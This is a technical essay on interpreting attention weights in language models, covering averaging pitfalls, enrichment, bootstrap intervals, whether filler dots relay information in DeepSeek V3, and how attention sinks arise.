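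In a large model, averaging over heads can hide the specialized ones. If 20 of DeepSeek V3's 7,808 heads gave 70% of their weight to the filler and the rest gave 2%, the mean would be 2.2%, compared with 2.0% without those 20 heads. A useful report therefore gives the mean together with the distribution over heads, or at least with the heads that give the most weight to the question and the filler.

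Listing the top heads can mislead, because some head will always come first. *BERTology Meets Biology* (2020), which studies a model trained on protein sequences, addresses this by including a randomized version of the model for comparison. For each amino acid, it reports the highest share of attention that any head gives it, alongside how common the amino acid is in the data. Aspartic acid makes up 5.8% of the data but receives 79.9% of one head's attention in the trained model. Even in the randomized model, one head gives cysteine 9.3% of its attention, about seven times cysteine's 1.3% share of the data. For glutamine, the highest share is larger in the randomized model (9.2%) than in the trained one (7.1%).

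Choosing the heads on half of the questions and measuring them on the other half removes the part of the effect due to chance differences between questions. It doesn't help if a head has a stable preference for a position or character that has nothing to do with the task. A better comparison for filler is neutral text of the same length in the same place. If the best filler head gives that text just as much weight, it is probably responding to the position.

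### Pooling layers or keeping them apart

Averaging over layers loses information in the same way, and plotting one point per layer takes no extra work. In *LayerCake*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) publish such curves as part of a method for reducing factual errors. They ran Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They sorted each question's tokens into punctuation, conceptual words such as "sport" and "Japan", and functional words such as "the" and "in". Then, for each layer, they summed the attention weights from the first answer token to each type and averaged the totals over all questions.

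| Layers | Attention from the first answer token |
|---|---|
| 0–4 | Punctuation gets the largest share |
| 5–16 | Attention gradually moves to conceptual words |
| 17–27 | The share of conceptual words falls |
| 28–31 | The share of conceptual words rises again |

Functional words received a low share of the attention throughout. The share for conceptual words rose, fell and rose again across the 32 layers, which a single average would have hidden.

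The result for punctuation is harder to interpret, because Wu and colleagues count the marker that starts the text as punctuation. This marker is a typical attention sink, and in their worked example ("What is the most popular sport in Japan?") it drew strong attention in almost every layer. Labeling it separately would have shown how much attention question marks and commas received. Sink tokens can also be left out, but this changes what the remaining shares mean. Interpreting the shares also requires token counts. The example has two punctuation tokens, four conceptual words and four functional words, so evenly spread attention would give them 20%, 40% and 40%.

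Wu and colleagues then blocked attention to each type of token at different depths and measured the loss of accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. Blocking in the early layers did the most damage. Blocking punctuation hurt accuracy the most, while blocking functional words had little effect. This roughly matches the attention curves, although those come from a different dataset. The large effect of punctuation may be due to the start marker, as Wu and colleagues suggest. Blocking the marker pushes its weight onto other tokens, which can disrupt the model even if the marker carried no information.

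The shape of a layer curve can depend on the task. *On the Limits of Token Reduction for Efficient Unified Vision Language Training* (2026) reports that attention to image tokens dropped sharply in the deeper layers in the image understanding task but stayed high in the image generation task. So it would be risky to pick the layer with the most attention to filler on one task and measure only that layer on another.

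Pooling over layers is less of a problem when attention changes in the same direction in all of them. Leng and colleagues found that attention to the image declined as their models wrote longer answers, both in the average over layers and in the individual layers across most of the decoder. However, their two plots show only one example each, a mathematics problem and a text-recognition task, so they demonstrate how to check the layers but are weak evidence of a general trend.

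Neither an average nor a curve shows how information moves from one layer to the next. If a dot copies something from the question in layer 10 and the answer position attends to that dot in layer 30, the answer position's row of attention weights includes only the second step. Tracing both steps requires combining the layers into paths.

### Mass or enrichment

Mass and enrichment can rank segments differently. In the four-head example, the question has more mass than the filler (0.20 vs. 0.17) but less enrichment (1.3 vs. 1.7), because it has 1.5 times as many tokens. Mass is the better measure of how much of a head's weight went to a segment, while enrichment shows whether the segment received more than its length would predict. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* reports enrichment under the name "attention lift".

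*EWAM* (2026), which describes a model for controlling robots, reports both measures. The model attends mainly to the current camera image in its shallow layers and more to predicted future images in its deeper layers. The future images overtake the current one at layer 13 by mass but at layer 14 by enrichment. The measures differ because the future images have 240 tokens and the current one has 120, so the future images need twice the mass to reach the same enrichment.

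The gap can be much larger. In *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran the image model LLaVA-1.5-7B on 1,000 image-text pairs. Image tokens made up 64% of the input on average, but the system prompt received 85% of the attention in the deeper layers. The image therefore received at most 15%, an enrichment of about 0.23 or less. Per token, the system prompt received 472 times as much attention as the image.

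Enrichment can be misleading when prompts differ in length. If someone added 100 example tokens to the four-head prompt and no head gave them any weight, the question's mass would stay at 0.20, but its share of the tokens would fall from 15% to 7.5% and its enrichment would double to 2.7. Comparing two segments within one prompt avoids this because the total length cancels out. In the four-head prompt, a filler token gets 0.017 of the weight on average and a question token gets 0.013, and the 100 added tokens would change neither average.

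The order of averaging also matters. Suppose filler makes up 10% of one prompt and receives 20% of the weight, while in another prompt it makes up 50% and receives 25%. The enrichments are 2.0 and 0.5, which average 1.25, so filler appears to get more than its share of attention. Dividing the mean mass by the mean share instead gives 0.75, so it appears to get less. *EWAM* computes enrichment from each task's own token counts and then averages over tasks. Computing it per prompt before averaging, and reporting different filler lengths separately, makes the number easier to interpret.

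An enrichment above 1 also doesn't show that a head attends to a segment because of its content. Heads often favour recent tokens and the start of the text, and filler comes right before the answer label, so its position alone could raise its enrichment. Uniform attention is a convenient reference, but the attention given to neutral text in the same place is a more realistic one.

### One position or several

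The answer position is the natural row to start with, but it is easy to pick the row next to it by mistake. Wu and colleagues say their weights come from the first predicted token, which could mean the position that predicts "Baseball" or the next one, where "Baseball" is already part of the input. For a one-word answer the difference matters, because the later row can only help explain what the model writes after its answer.

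Measuring whether the dots attend to the question requires the same sums for the rows of the filler positions. These rows should stay separate from the answer row, and their enrichments need new token shares because each dot can attend to a different number of tokens. In the four-head prompt, the first dot can attend to 86 tokens, of which only one (itself) is filler. The last dot can attend to 95, ten of them filler. The filler's share of the available tokens rises from 1.2% to 10.5% between the first dot and the last, so attention mass on filler could grow for that reason alone.

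*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) averages over all positions to measure how much attention each token of a document receives overall, and compares the results for 67 models. Such an average would reveal little about what the model attends to when it answers a 100-token prompt, because the answer row would be only one of 100. Early tokens also appear in more rows than late ones because of the causal mask.

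Averages over a long reply have a similar problem. Chen and colleagues add up the attention from all the tokens of a response, so their figures describe the writing of whole replies. Leng and colleagues observed that a model's own earlier words take up more of its attention as the reply grows. Questions answered with a single number largely avoid this problem.

### Putting intervals on the result

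Brauer and colleagues report their attention shares without intervals, so it is hard to judge whether a difference of a few points would hold up with other questions. A bootstrap is a simple way to get intervals. With 100 questions, this means drawing 100 at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and computing the mean mass again. After several thousand repeats, the middle 95% of these means gives the interval. *Beyond the Opening* (2026), a paper on how a model's first word affects the length of its reasoning, resamples questions to get similar intervals for its attention curves.

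The confidence interval should come from resampling questions rather than heads. DeepSeek V3 produces 7,808 rows for each question, one per head, or 780,800 for 100 questions. These rows all come from the same 100 texts, so treating them as independent measurements would make the interval far too narrow. If the mean mass on filler varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.05, its standard error over 100 questions is 0.005, and a mean of 0.17 would have an interval of about 0.16 to 0.18. The measurement includes every head in the model, so differences between heads are not sampling error, and a histogram describes them better than an interval.

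A comparison between two conditions should use the same questions for both in every bootstrap draw. To do this, one computes the difference for each question (for example, its attention mass on the examples with filler minus its mass on them without filler) and bootstraps the mean of these differences. This removes variation caused by some questions drawing more attention than others in every condition.

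Questions may also overlap. For one-fact addition, Brauer and colleagues built 800 questions from at most 319 facts, so many must share a fact and differ only in the number to add. Questions that share a fact, such as two about Mozart's age, are not fully independent. Resampling facts, and keeping all the questions about each fact together, accounts for this.

Testing many heads separately calls for a stricter threshold. DeepSeek V3 has 7,808 heads, so at the usual 5% significance level, about 390 would appear to change their attention even if none did. *BERTology Meets Biology* uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For DeepSeek V3, the threshold would be about 0.000006 per head. Picking the highest of 61 layers and reporting its value as if it were the only one measured raises the same concern on a smaller scale.

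Brauer and colleagues use the same five worked examples in every prompt for a given task. An interval computed by resampling questions therefore applies only to those five examples, and other examples might attract more or less attention. Repeating the measurement with several sets of examples would show how much the shares depend on them.

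## How attention shifts when filler is added

Brauer and colleagues found that on one-fact addition, DeepSeek V3 attends less to the question itself and more to the filler when a row of dots separates the question from the answer. They concluded that the dots relay information from the question to the answer position. The attention shares are consistent with this explanation but also with others, mainly because each share is an average over many heads.

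### The shares at layer 40

The measurements come from the 4-bit copy of DeepSeek V3, with 100 examples per condition and five segments. With or without filler, the answer position gives about 70 to 90% of its attention to the system prompt and the examples, probably in large part because they contain attention sinks. Brauer and colleagues treat the remaining 20% or so as the attention available for working out the answer, and they found the shift there.

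Without filler, attention to the question peaks at 15.8% in layer 40 of 61. The table compares attention at that layer across conditions. The last column is the remaining attention, assuming the segments add up to 100%.

| Attention from the answer position at layer 40 | Question | Filler | All other segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filler | 15.8% | – | 84% |
| 10 dots | 3–4% | 13% | 83–84% |
| 100 dots | 3–4% | 18% | 78–79% |

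With 10 dots, the question loses about 12 points of attention and the filler gains 13, so nearly all of the filler's share could have come from the question. With 100 dots, the filler gets 5 points more than with 10, but the question loses no more. The extra points must have come from the system prompt, the examples or the answer label. Brauer and colleagues describe the shift as attention redirected from the question to the filler, which fits the 10-dot result better than the 100-dot result.

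Some of the fall could simply reflect longer prompts. The 240-token prompt from the earlier example is roughly the size of the published one. With dots in each of the five examples and after the question, its token counts and the measured shares give approximate enrichments:

| | Question's share of tokens | Question's enrichment | Filler's share of tokens | Filler's enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
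| No filler | 10.4% | 1.5 | – | – |
| 10 dots | 8.3% | 0.4–0.5 | 3.3% | 3.9 |
| 100 dots | 3.0% | 1.0–1.3 | 11.9% | 1.5 |

The 10-dot condition is more informative because it lengthens the prompt by only a quarter, yet attention to the question falls to a quarter of its former value or less. With 100 dots in six places, the prompt is three and a half times as long, and the question gets about as much attention as its length predicts.

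Compression probably didn't produce a shift this large, though nobody has ruled it out. The compressed copy stores most weights in 4 bits but keeps one of the matrices used to compute the keys and values at 16 bits. Brauer and colleagues ran a different analysis, of the residual stream on two-fact addition, on both the compressed copy and the official 8-bit version, and found nearly the same pattern in each. They don't report attention shares for the 8-bit version, for Kimi K2 or for their other tasks.

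### From the question to the dots to the answer

Brauer and colleagues found that filler positions give 5 to 12% of their attention to the question in the middle layers. At layer 40, late filler positions also give 19 to 23% of their attention to earlier filler, whether the filler is short or long. For "What is the atomic number of silicon plus 62?", this would let the model retrieve 14 at the early filler dots and add 62 at the later ones.

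The 5 to 12% is hard to judge without a baseline. In the 240-token prompt with 10 dots added throughout, a dot that spread its attention evenly would give the question about 8%, near the middle of the measured range. With 100 dots it would give only 3%, so any value in the range would be more than an even spread would give. Brauer and colleagues don't report which filler lengths produced which values. The evidence for this part of the relay is stronger if the high values come from short filler than if they come only from long filler.

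Attention among the dots clearly exceeds what length predicts, since evenly spread attention would give the earlier filler about 3% with 10 dots and 12% with 100. This would be expected even if the dots held no information about silicon, because many heads favour recent tokens, and the most recent tokens for a late dot are other dots. A head that attends to tokens similar to the current one would give the same result.

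The order of the layers matters too. If the answer position attends to the dots at layer 40, it cannot use what the dots take from the question at layer 45. The phrase "middle layers" doesn't specify which happens first. Plotting attention from the dots to the question alongside attention from the answer position to the dots would show whether the first rises before the second. Even if it does, that would not show that the answer position receives the same information the dots took from the question. Brauer and colleagues base that claim instead on readouts of the residual stream and transplants of cached keys and values between prompts.

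The averages also combine questions where filler changed the answer with questions where it didn't. If attention shifts just as much on questions the model already answered correctly without dots, the shift alone cannot explain the gain.

### Maps from a much smaller model

Jang and colleagues looked at attention from the filler positions in Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. They published attention maps for individual heads on one multiple-choice question, number 123 in the clinical knowledge part of MMLU, with 16 spaces as filler. The question is about the creatine kinase reaction, and the correct option is D, "inhibited by low pH in the muscle".

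In some early heads, average attention scores were higher among the spaces than among other parts of the prompt. Across many layers and heads, the spaces attended to the original text similarly, whatever their position in the row. Some heads in the middle layers attended strongly to "kinase" and to words in the options. In one map at layer 23, the spaces attended strongly to option D. Jang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model begins to decide on the correct answer there, and conclude that the filler takes part in answering the question.

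One question is weak evidence for this. The correct answer, D, is also the last option before the spaces, so a head that attends mostly to recent tokens would produce the same map if the answer were A. Shuffling the options and repeating the measurement over several hundred questions would show whether the heads follow the correct answer or its position. The heads were also selected, so some may attend to the correct option by chance.

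Jang and colleagues chose the question because Gemma got it wrong without filler and right with it. Across MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, however, adding the same 16 spaces changed about 350 more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. An attention map from a question that Gemma got wrong only with filler would be just as relevant. If the spaces in that map also attended to words like "kinase" and to the options, the pattern would explain little about why filler helps.

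The only other example is a set of attention maps for SmolLM2-1.7B on one elementary mathematics question, with 64 periods as filler. Jang and colleagues mostly describe what the filler attends to, so the maps support at most the question-to-filler part of the relay. They give no figure for how much the answer position attends to the filler, so they aren't a second measurement of the shift in DeepSeek V3.

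### Could the dots simply crowd out the question?

Attention to the question can fall for a dull reason: as in the Mozart example, added tokens take weight from the rest even if no other score changes. Let $Z$ be the sum of the exponentiated scores without filler and $F$ the sum over the dots. Adding the dots changes the weight of every other token from $a_i$ to

$$a_i' = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{Z + F} = a_i\,(1 - f), \qquad f = \frac{F}{Z + F},$$

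where $s_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $f$ is the share of the head's weight that goes to the dots. This is renormalisation: every other token loses the same fraction of its weight.

If every head gave 13% of its weight to the dots, the question's share would fall from 15.8% to 15.8 × 0.87 = 13.7%. The measured share is 3 to 4%. This larger drop implies that the model's queries changed to give the question less weight only if all heads are alike.

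Suppose instead that 16% of the heads attend only to the question and the rest give it no weight. When the dots are added, only the question heads attend to them, putting 80% of their weight there.

| | All heads alike | 16% of heads on the question | Measured, 10 dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question, no filler | 15.8% | 16.0% | 15.8% |
| Filler | 13.0% | 12.8% | 13% |
| Question, with filler | 13.7% | 3.2% | 3–4% |

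The middle column matches the measurements closely, even though the original tokens' scores haven't changed. In DeepSeek V3, 16% is about 20 of the 128 heads in a layer. The dots wouldn't need unusually high scores to take most of a head's attention. If a head gives nearly all its weight to the word "silicon", adding ten dots that each score 0.9 lower than "silicon" would shift 80% of the weight to the dots.

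The two cases differ because renormalisation happens in each head separately. If $q_h$ is the question's share in head $h$ without filler and $f_h$ is the share that this head gives to the dots, the new average is

$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_h q_h(1-f_h) = \bar{q}\,(1-\bar{f}) - \mathrm{cov}(q,f).$$

The covariance is zero when all heads are alike, and large when the heads that attended most to the question also attend most to the dots. The published averages give $\bar{q}$ and $\bar{f}$ but not the covariance, so they can't be used to tell whether attention shifted because the query changed or because of renormalisation.

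Renormalisation alone could explain the shift only if attention to the question were uneven across heads or across questions. With 10 dots, the question lost 11.8 to 12.8 points while the filler gained 13, so 91 to 98% of the filler's weight would have to come from the question. Since a head can lose no more weight than it had, at least 15 or so of the 128 heads would have to give the question nearly all their weight in the baseline, or many more would have to do so on some questions but not others. Anyone with the weights for each head could check this in a histogram.

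The dots in the worked examples also add to the softmax denominator, and any weight they take counts towards the examples. If the baseline examples have no dots, renormalisation could therefore reduce attention to the question by more than the filler's 13% suggests, and fewer specialized heads would be needed.

Averages across attention heads can be misleading, and plotting each head separately helps avoid this. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) does so for BERT, an earlier language model that attends to text in both directions, using 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. Each point in its plots shows one head's average attention to a type of token. Early heads often attend to the marker at the start of the text, middle heads to the separator between passages, and deep heads to periods and commas. Many heads give these tokens more than half of their attention. Periods in ordinary text contain no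 hidden arithmetic, so attention to dots alone is not evidence of computation. BERT is too different from DeepSeek V3 for these findings to predict how DeepSeek V3's attention shifts when filler is added.

### Telling the two apart

Under pure renormalisation, the tokens already in the prompt keep their proportions. One can check this for each head by dividing the question's new mass by 1 minus the mass on all added dots and comparing the result with the baseline. In the example's question heads, this gives 0.20 / (1 − 0.80) = 1, the same value as without filler.

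The division has to come before the averaging. Dividing afterwards gives 3.2% / (1 − 0.128) = 3.7% in the same example, which looks like a large drop from 16% even though no head has changed its scores. Dividing the published averages would lead to the same mistake.

If the proportions do change, the scores have changed, but the head may still be selecting for the question's content. DeepSeek V3, like most current models, encodes positions by rotating parts of its queries and keys, so a score depends partly on the distance between two tokens, and adding dots increases the distance to the question. Distance alone seems unlikely to explain the result here, because attention to the question was about as low with 10 dots as with 100. However, a head's scores could also change over the first few tokens of extra distance and then change little as more are added.

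A constant proportion also doesn't show whether the head's query changed in a way that raised the dots' scores, because the run without filler has no dots to score. To check, a researcher can take the query from that run, adjust it for position, and compute its scores for the dots' keys from the run with filler. If the old query scores the dots as highly as the new one does, a change in the query isn't needed to explain their scores.

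This would not be evidence against a relay. A dot that has copied "silicon" into its residual stream may produce a key similar to that of "silicon". A head whose query matches that word would then attend to the dots with the same query and read the same information from them. A head that attends to the dots because they are recent punctuation would produce the same weights. Attention weights can't distinguish these two cases because they don't show what the dots contain.

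### Other layers and single dots

Without filler, attention to the question was highest at layer 40. Comparing the two conditions at that layer is biased towards showing a fall, because attention with filler may peak at a different layer. If the dots moved the peak from layer 40 to layer 25, the comparison at layer 40 would show a large loss even though the answer position attended to the question just as much overall.

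Brauer and colleagues partly address this by reporting that the displacement is consistent from layer 30 to layer 50, so a shift of a few layers would not explain it. But DeepSeek V3 has about 40 layers outside that band, and a rise in attention in some of them could offset part of the loss. The full curve for both conditions would resolve this, as would each condition's own peak and its average over all layers. Layers below 40 are of particular interest because attention there could copy information from the question into the answer position's residual stream, where it would remain available to later layers.

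Attention per dot falls about sevenfold as the row grows from ten dots to a hundred. Ten dots receive 13% of the attention, or 1.3% each, while a hundred receive 18%, or 0.18% each. The filler segment may also include three positions for "Filler:", as the position counts for another experiment suggest. In that case, attention per position falls slightly less than sixfold.

This fall is evidence against all heads treating every dot alike, though it doesn't mean that a long row is less useful. If each head gave 13% of its attention to ten dots and scored a hundred dots the same way, the hundred would get 60%, but the measured figure is 18%. So either the dots score lower in a longer row, or most of the filler's weight comes from heads that already give nearly all their attention to the dots when there are only ten. In those heads, adding ninety dots can barely raise the filler's total, so each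 dot gets a smaller share.

The example with 16% of heads on the question needs a correction for the same reason. With a hundred dots at unchanged scores, those heads would keep only 2.4% of their weight on the question, and the question's average share would fall to 0.4% instead of staying at 3 to 4%. A mixed layer would fit better. If 16 heads gave nearly all their weight to the dots at either length and four kept attending to the question, the question's share would stay at about 3%. The filler's extra 5 points would then come from heads that had been attending to the other segments. Averages at two lengths therefore rule out some explanations, but not renormalisation.

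The dots need not all get the same attention, either. The answer position could take most of its 18% from five dots and almost nothing from the other 95. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* gives a reason to look at individual positions. When Qwen3-235B counted variables in code, filler made of animal names helped a lot and Fibonacci numbers only a little. The experimenters then placed 50 tokens of one type before 50 of the other, in both orders. The difference in results suggests that early filler matters more than late filler. Plotting the answer position's attention to each dot in order would show whether the early dots also get more of it, which the segment's total can't show.

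### Redistribution without a relay

Filler could help even if it held no information about the question. Some heads at the answer position might copy numbers from the worked examples, and these numbers might interfere with the sum. If so, dots that took some of those heads' attention would reduce the interference, provided that the dots' own value vectors contributed little. With 100 dots, the extra 5 points of attention that filler gains come from outside the question. This is consistent with the explanation, but the attention could equally have come from an attention sink rather than the examples.

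Qwen3-235B kept its gain from filler on multiplication even when the filler could not attend to the question. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* suggests that this was due to redistributed attention or an effect of position. The prompt had no worked examples that could have interfered, but the instructions or parts of the question could have.

For DeepSeek V3, the effect of dot placement makes it less likely that redistribution alone explains the gain. Brauer and colleagues found no gain from dots before the question, even though those dots can also take weight from the system prompt and the examples. Redistribution could still explain the difference if dots have to be close to the answer position to attract enough weight. Measuring the answer position's attention to dots in both places would test this. If dots before the question take just as much weight from the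 same segments and still don't help, redistribution alone doesn't explain the gain.

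## Why most attention goes to the system prompt and the examples

When Brauer and colleagues looked for the effect of filler, they set aside the 70 to 90% of attention that falls on the system prompt and the examples. Many heads attend to the first token when there is nothing to retrieve, so a large share of attention on the early prompt can mean that those heads are retrieving very little. But the worked examples can also help the model by showing it what the task is and what form the answer should take, and a single total for the early prompt doesn't separate this useful attention from the rest.

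### Where a head puts weight it doesn't need

The term "attention sink" comes from the failure of a method for processing very long texts. The method keeps only the most recent keys and values in the KV cache and deletes the rest. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, tested it with Llama 2 13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. A perplexity of 5 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were guessing among five equally likely tokens.

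| Tokens in the cache | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 1,024 most recent | 5,158 |
| First 4 and 1,020 most recent | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4, and 1,020 most recent | 5.60 |

Line breaks contain nothing about the book, so the model needed tokens in those positions but not the original words. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the softmax, which forces each head's attention weights to sum to one. They say the model therefore learns to put excess weight on the first few tokens. Deleting those tokens removes a large part of the softmax denominator, and the weight moves to tokens that would otherwise have received little. The first tokens are easy to train for this role because every later position can attend to them.

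A sink gets most of a head's attention by default, when no other token matches the query well. For example, suppose a head can attend to 100 tokens, and the first, the sink, scores 5 while the rest score 0. The exponentials are 148 for the first token and 1 for each of the others, so the first token gets 60% of the weight. If one of the others matches the query and scores 9, its exponential is 8,103. That token then gets 97% of the weight and the first token gets 2%.

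Now suppose there is no match, and someone adds 100 dots that also score 0. The dots get 29% of the weight, and the first token's share falls to 43%. A table of segment totals would show that 29% as attention to filler, even though the head still isn't retrieving anything in particular.

### A close match with little to copy

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, looked at why the first token scores so highly in Llama 3 8B. The dot product behind a score depends on the lengths of the query and key and on the angle $\theta$ between them:

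$$q \cdot k = \lVert q \rVert \, \lVert k \rVert \cos\theta.$$

From about the third layer on, the first token's key vector is much shorter than those of other tokens, which lowers its attention score. But it points in a direction close to that of most queries, which raises the score by more than the short length lowers it. The first token's value vector is also very short, so a head that gives it most of the attention weight adds little to the residual stream.

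Gu and colleagues then trained small models, with about 60 million parameters, to find out what the sink depends on. They counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 30% of its attention on average, which 18% of heads did in the standard model. In another version, they gave each head an extra learned key whose value was fixed at zero, so attending to it contributed nothing. In that version, 73% of heads used the extra key as a sink, none used the first token, and the model predicted text just as well. When the extra key had a large value instead, heads largely stopped using it and returned to the first token. This is good evidence that heads attend heavily to a sink because it has little content.

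They also replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each score into a weight separately, so the weights don't have to sum to 1. In models with 1 billion parameters, the share of heads with a sink fell from 45% to 2.5%, and prediction got only slightly worse. In the small models, sinks came back when they forced the sigmoid weights to sum to 1. The requirement that the weights sum to 1 therefore explains at least part of the effect.

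### How large sinks get, and whether models need them

In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues used a stricter threshold on the Llama 3.1 models. They counted the heads that give the marker at the start of the text at least 80% of their attention, on average over 170 prompts.

| Model | Heads | Heads with a strong sink |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 46% |
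| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,128 | 78% |

In the largest model, the start marker must therefore receive at least 0.78 × 0.8 = 62% of all attention. Barbero and colleagues give a figure of almost 80% in their introduction, but this seems to be the share of heads rather than of attention.

Some researchers argue that sinks are useful because they limit how much positions mix. Every attention layer blends information from different tokens, and after a hundred layers the residual streams could become too similar to tell apart. A head that attends to a sink leaves its own position nearly unchanged. For example, one first-layer head in Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start marker. The apostrophe has the largest value vector in the example and the start marker has the smallest, so the head adds little when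 it attends to the start marker.

In another test, Barbero and colleagues changed a single word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread through Gemma 7B. It spread much further when they removed the start marker. However, this result may partly reflect other damage from removing the marker. In small models that they had trained with the marker always in first place, leaving it out raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Their training runs separately support the account, since models trained on longer texts developed more sinks, and those trained on 128 tokens at a time had almost none.

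The sigmoid models of Gu and colleagues, which predicted text almost as well without sinks, don't necessarily contradict this. They had at most 1 billion parameters, and mixing should be worst in large models. A sigmoid head can also give low weight to every token, so it doesn't need a sink to stay inactive.

Sinks arise in different ways in different models. In GPT-2, according to *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026), the sink depends on a learned offset in the queries, on how the first feed-forward layer transforms the position signal, and on the structure of the key matrix. Disrupting any one of them weakened, removed or moved the sink. But each of these components is absent from some models that still have sinks. Measuring where the sinks are in a new model is therefore safer than assuming they work as in GPT-2.

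The same paper notes reports of architectures with little or no sink. One way to avoid sinks is to build the default into the attention formula. Xiao and colleagues tested a version that adds 1 to the denominator:

$$a_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{1 + \sum_{j \le t} \exp(s_j)}.$$

This is equivalent to adding an invisible token with a key and value of zero. If all the real tokens have very negative scores, they get weights near zero. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) recommends learned biases of this general kind as a remedy for sinks. Another option is a gate, which multiplies a head's output by a number between 0 and 1, so it can switch the head off whatever its attention weights are.

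These designs change what the attention totals mean. With an extra term in the denominator, the weights on the real tokens sum to less than 1. A total of 0.7 therefore need not mean that some tokens have no label, because the missing 0.3 can be the weight on the built-in sink. With a gate, the weights still sum to 1, but a head can have 80% of its weight on the question while its output is almost zero.

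### Sinks beyond the first token

A sink can also form at the end of the text, as it does in the translation model NLLB-200. One half of this model processes the English sentence, and the other half writes the translation, using cross-attention to read the English tokens. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (Mutisya and Mugane, 2026) measured this cross-attention on 1,000 sentences for each of four African languages. The marker at the end of the English sentence received about 83% of it, while all the words together received 9 to 17%.

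The end marker contains almost no information about which word to translate next, but it is present in every sentence, so the model can attend to it by default. The paper's figures for smaller segments are less reliable. Its main table puts the share of attention on language tags at about 2%, but a later passage puts it at 40 to 45%.

Some sinks appear only partway through a network. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, searched 11 model families and found them mainly in the Qwen models and their relatives. In one of these, a distilled 14-billion-parameter model that has DeepSeek's name but is not DeepSeek V3, the start marker and the next two tokens, which belong to the chat template, were sinks from the early layers on. Tokens at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 looked ordinary until layer 22, where a feed-forward layer turned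 them into sinks.

These secondary sinks can occur anywhere in the text, usually on tokens with little meaning, and last for 2 to 22 layers. They tend to appear where the start marker's share of attention is lowest, as if they were partly replacing it.

That matters for filler because dots have little meaning, and the main measurements for DeepSeek V3 come from layer 40 of 61. If some dots turn into sinks in the middle layers, they could gain attention without holding any information about the question. Wong and colleagues count a token as a sink if the cosine similarity between its residual stream and the start marker's is above 0.95 at the same layer. Checking the dots this way takes one run per prompt. Any dot above the threshold belongs with the sinks, even though it is labeled as filler.

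The most detailed count so far is in Oskin's *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026). He recorded all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on 2,048-token passages from four novels and sorted the attention weight by which tokens received it. Attention sinks received 60% overall, and their share ranged from 35–39% at layers 0 and 13 to 84% at layer 2.

| Target of the non-sink attention | Share |
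|---|---|
| The current token and the 64 before it | 52.5% |
| Content words further back | 18.4% |
| Function words further back | 17.3% |
| Earlier uses of the current word, sentence starts, numbers and other patterns | 11.7% |

Oskin names twelve operations (his table has thirteen rows) that together cover 82.7% of the non-sink attention. Distant function words make up the rest. Content words more than 64 tokens back received 18.4% of the non-sink attention, which is only about 7% of the total. In a prompt where 100 dots separate the question from the answer, the question would also be more than 64 tokens back. But the novels contain no questions or worked examples, so the shares may be different in prompts that do.

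To test whether the attention weight on sinks was useful, Oskin redistributed a head's sink weight evenly over the 64 most recent tokens. In the layers he tested, this hurt the model more than switching the head off. A head with most of its weight on a sink is therefore close to inactive, and forcing it to attend to nearby text adds noise.

His definition of a sink is too broad for segment totals. It includes the first 64 positions, every line break, and any token that gets more than 5% of a passage's attention. In many prompts, the first 64 tokens would cover the whole system prompt and part of the first example. The definition also groups all line breaks together, but at layer 2 the norm of the residual stream was 712 times the median at the first line break and about equal to the median at later ones.

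### When the model does use the examples

Sinks can't account for all the attention on worked examples, because blocking the right tokens in them makes models much worse. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*, gave models four examples of a classification task, such as sorting news articles by topic. They divided the tokens of each example into three types:

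- **content tokens**, the informative words of the article
- **stopword tokens**, such as commas, full stops and conjunctions
- **template tokens**, such as "Article:" and "Answer:".

The model first processed all the examples normally. Bai and colleagues then kept the new question from attending to one type of token in the examples. The labels, such as "Sports", stayed visible. The table shows the average accuracy with everything visible and how many points it changed when each type was hidden.

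| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything visible | 70.7% | 73.6% | 80.2% |
| Content hidden | −3.8 | −1.3 | −0.6 |
| Stopwords hidden | −2.5 | −2.9 | −0.8 |
| Template hidden | −32.8 | −33.5 | −22.8 |

The models barely needed to attend to the words that a person would read, but the last row may exaggerate the role of the template. For both Llama 2 models, the published accuracies with the template hidden are identical to those with the template and the stopwords both hidden, which should be a harder condition. Gemma 3 4B, by contrast, averaged 81% over three tasks with only the template hidden and 18% with only content and labels visible. It is safer to conclude that models need to attend to the template or the stopwords, and that either can partly replace the other.

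"Answer:" is useful because its position also stores information from the text before it. By the time the model reaches the new question, an "Answer:" in an example has already attended to that example's article. Bai and colleagues tested this by comparing accuracy when the content words were hidden only from the question with accuracy when they were deleted from the prompt. In both cases the question could attend only to labels, template and stopwords, but after deletion those tokens had no article to copy from. Deletion lowered accuracy from 72.8% to 54.9% in Llama 7B and from 80.1% to 70.4% in Llama 33B. The relay account proposes the same kind of storage for dots, which also have little content of their own.

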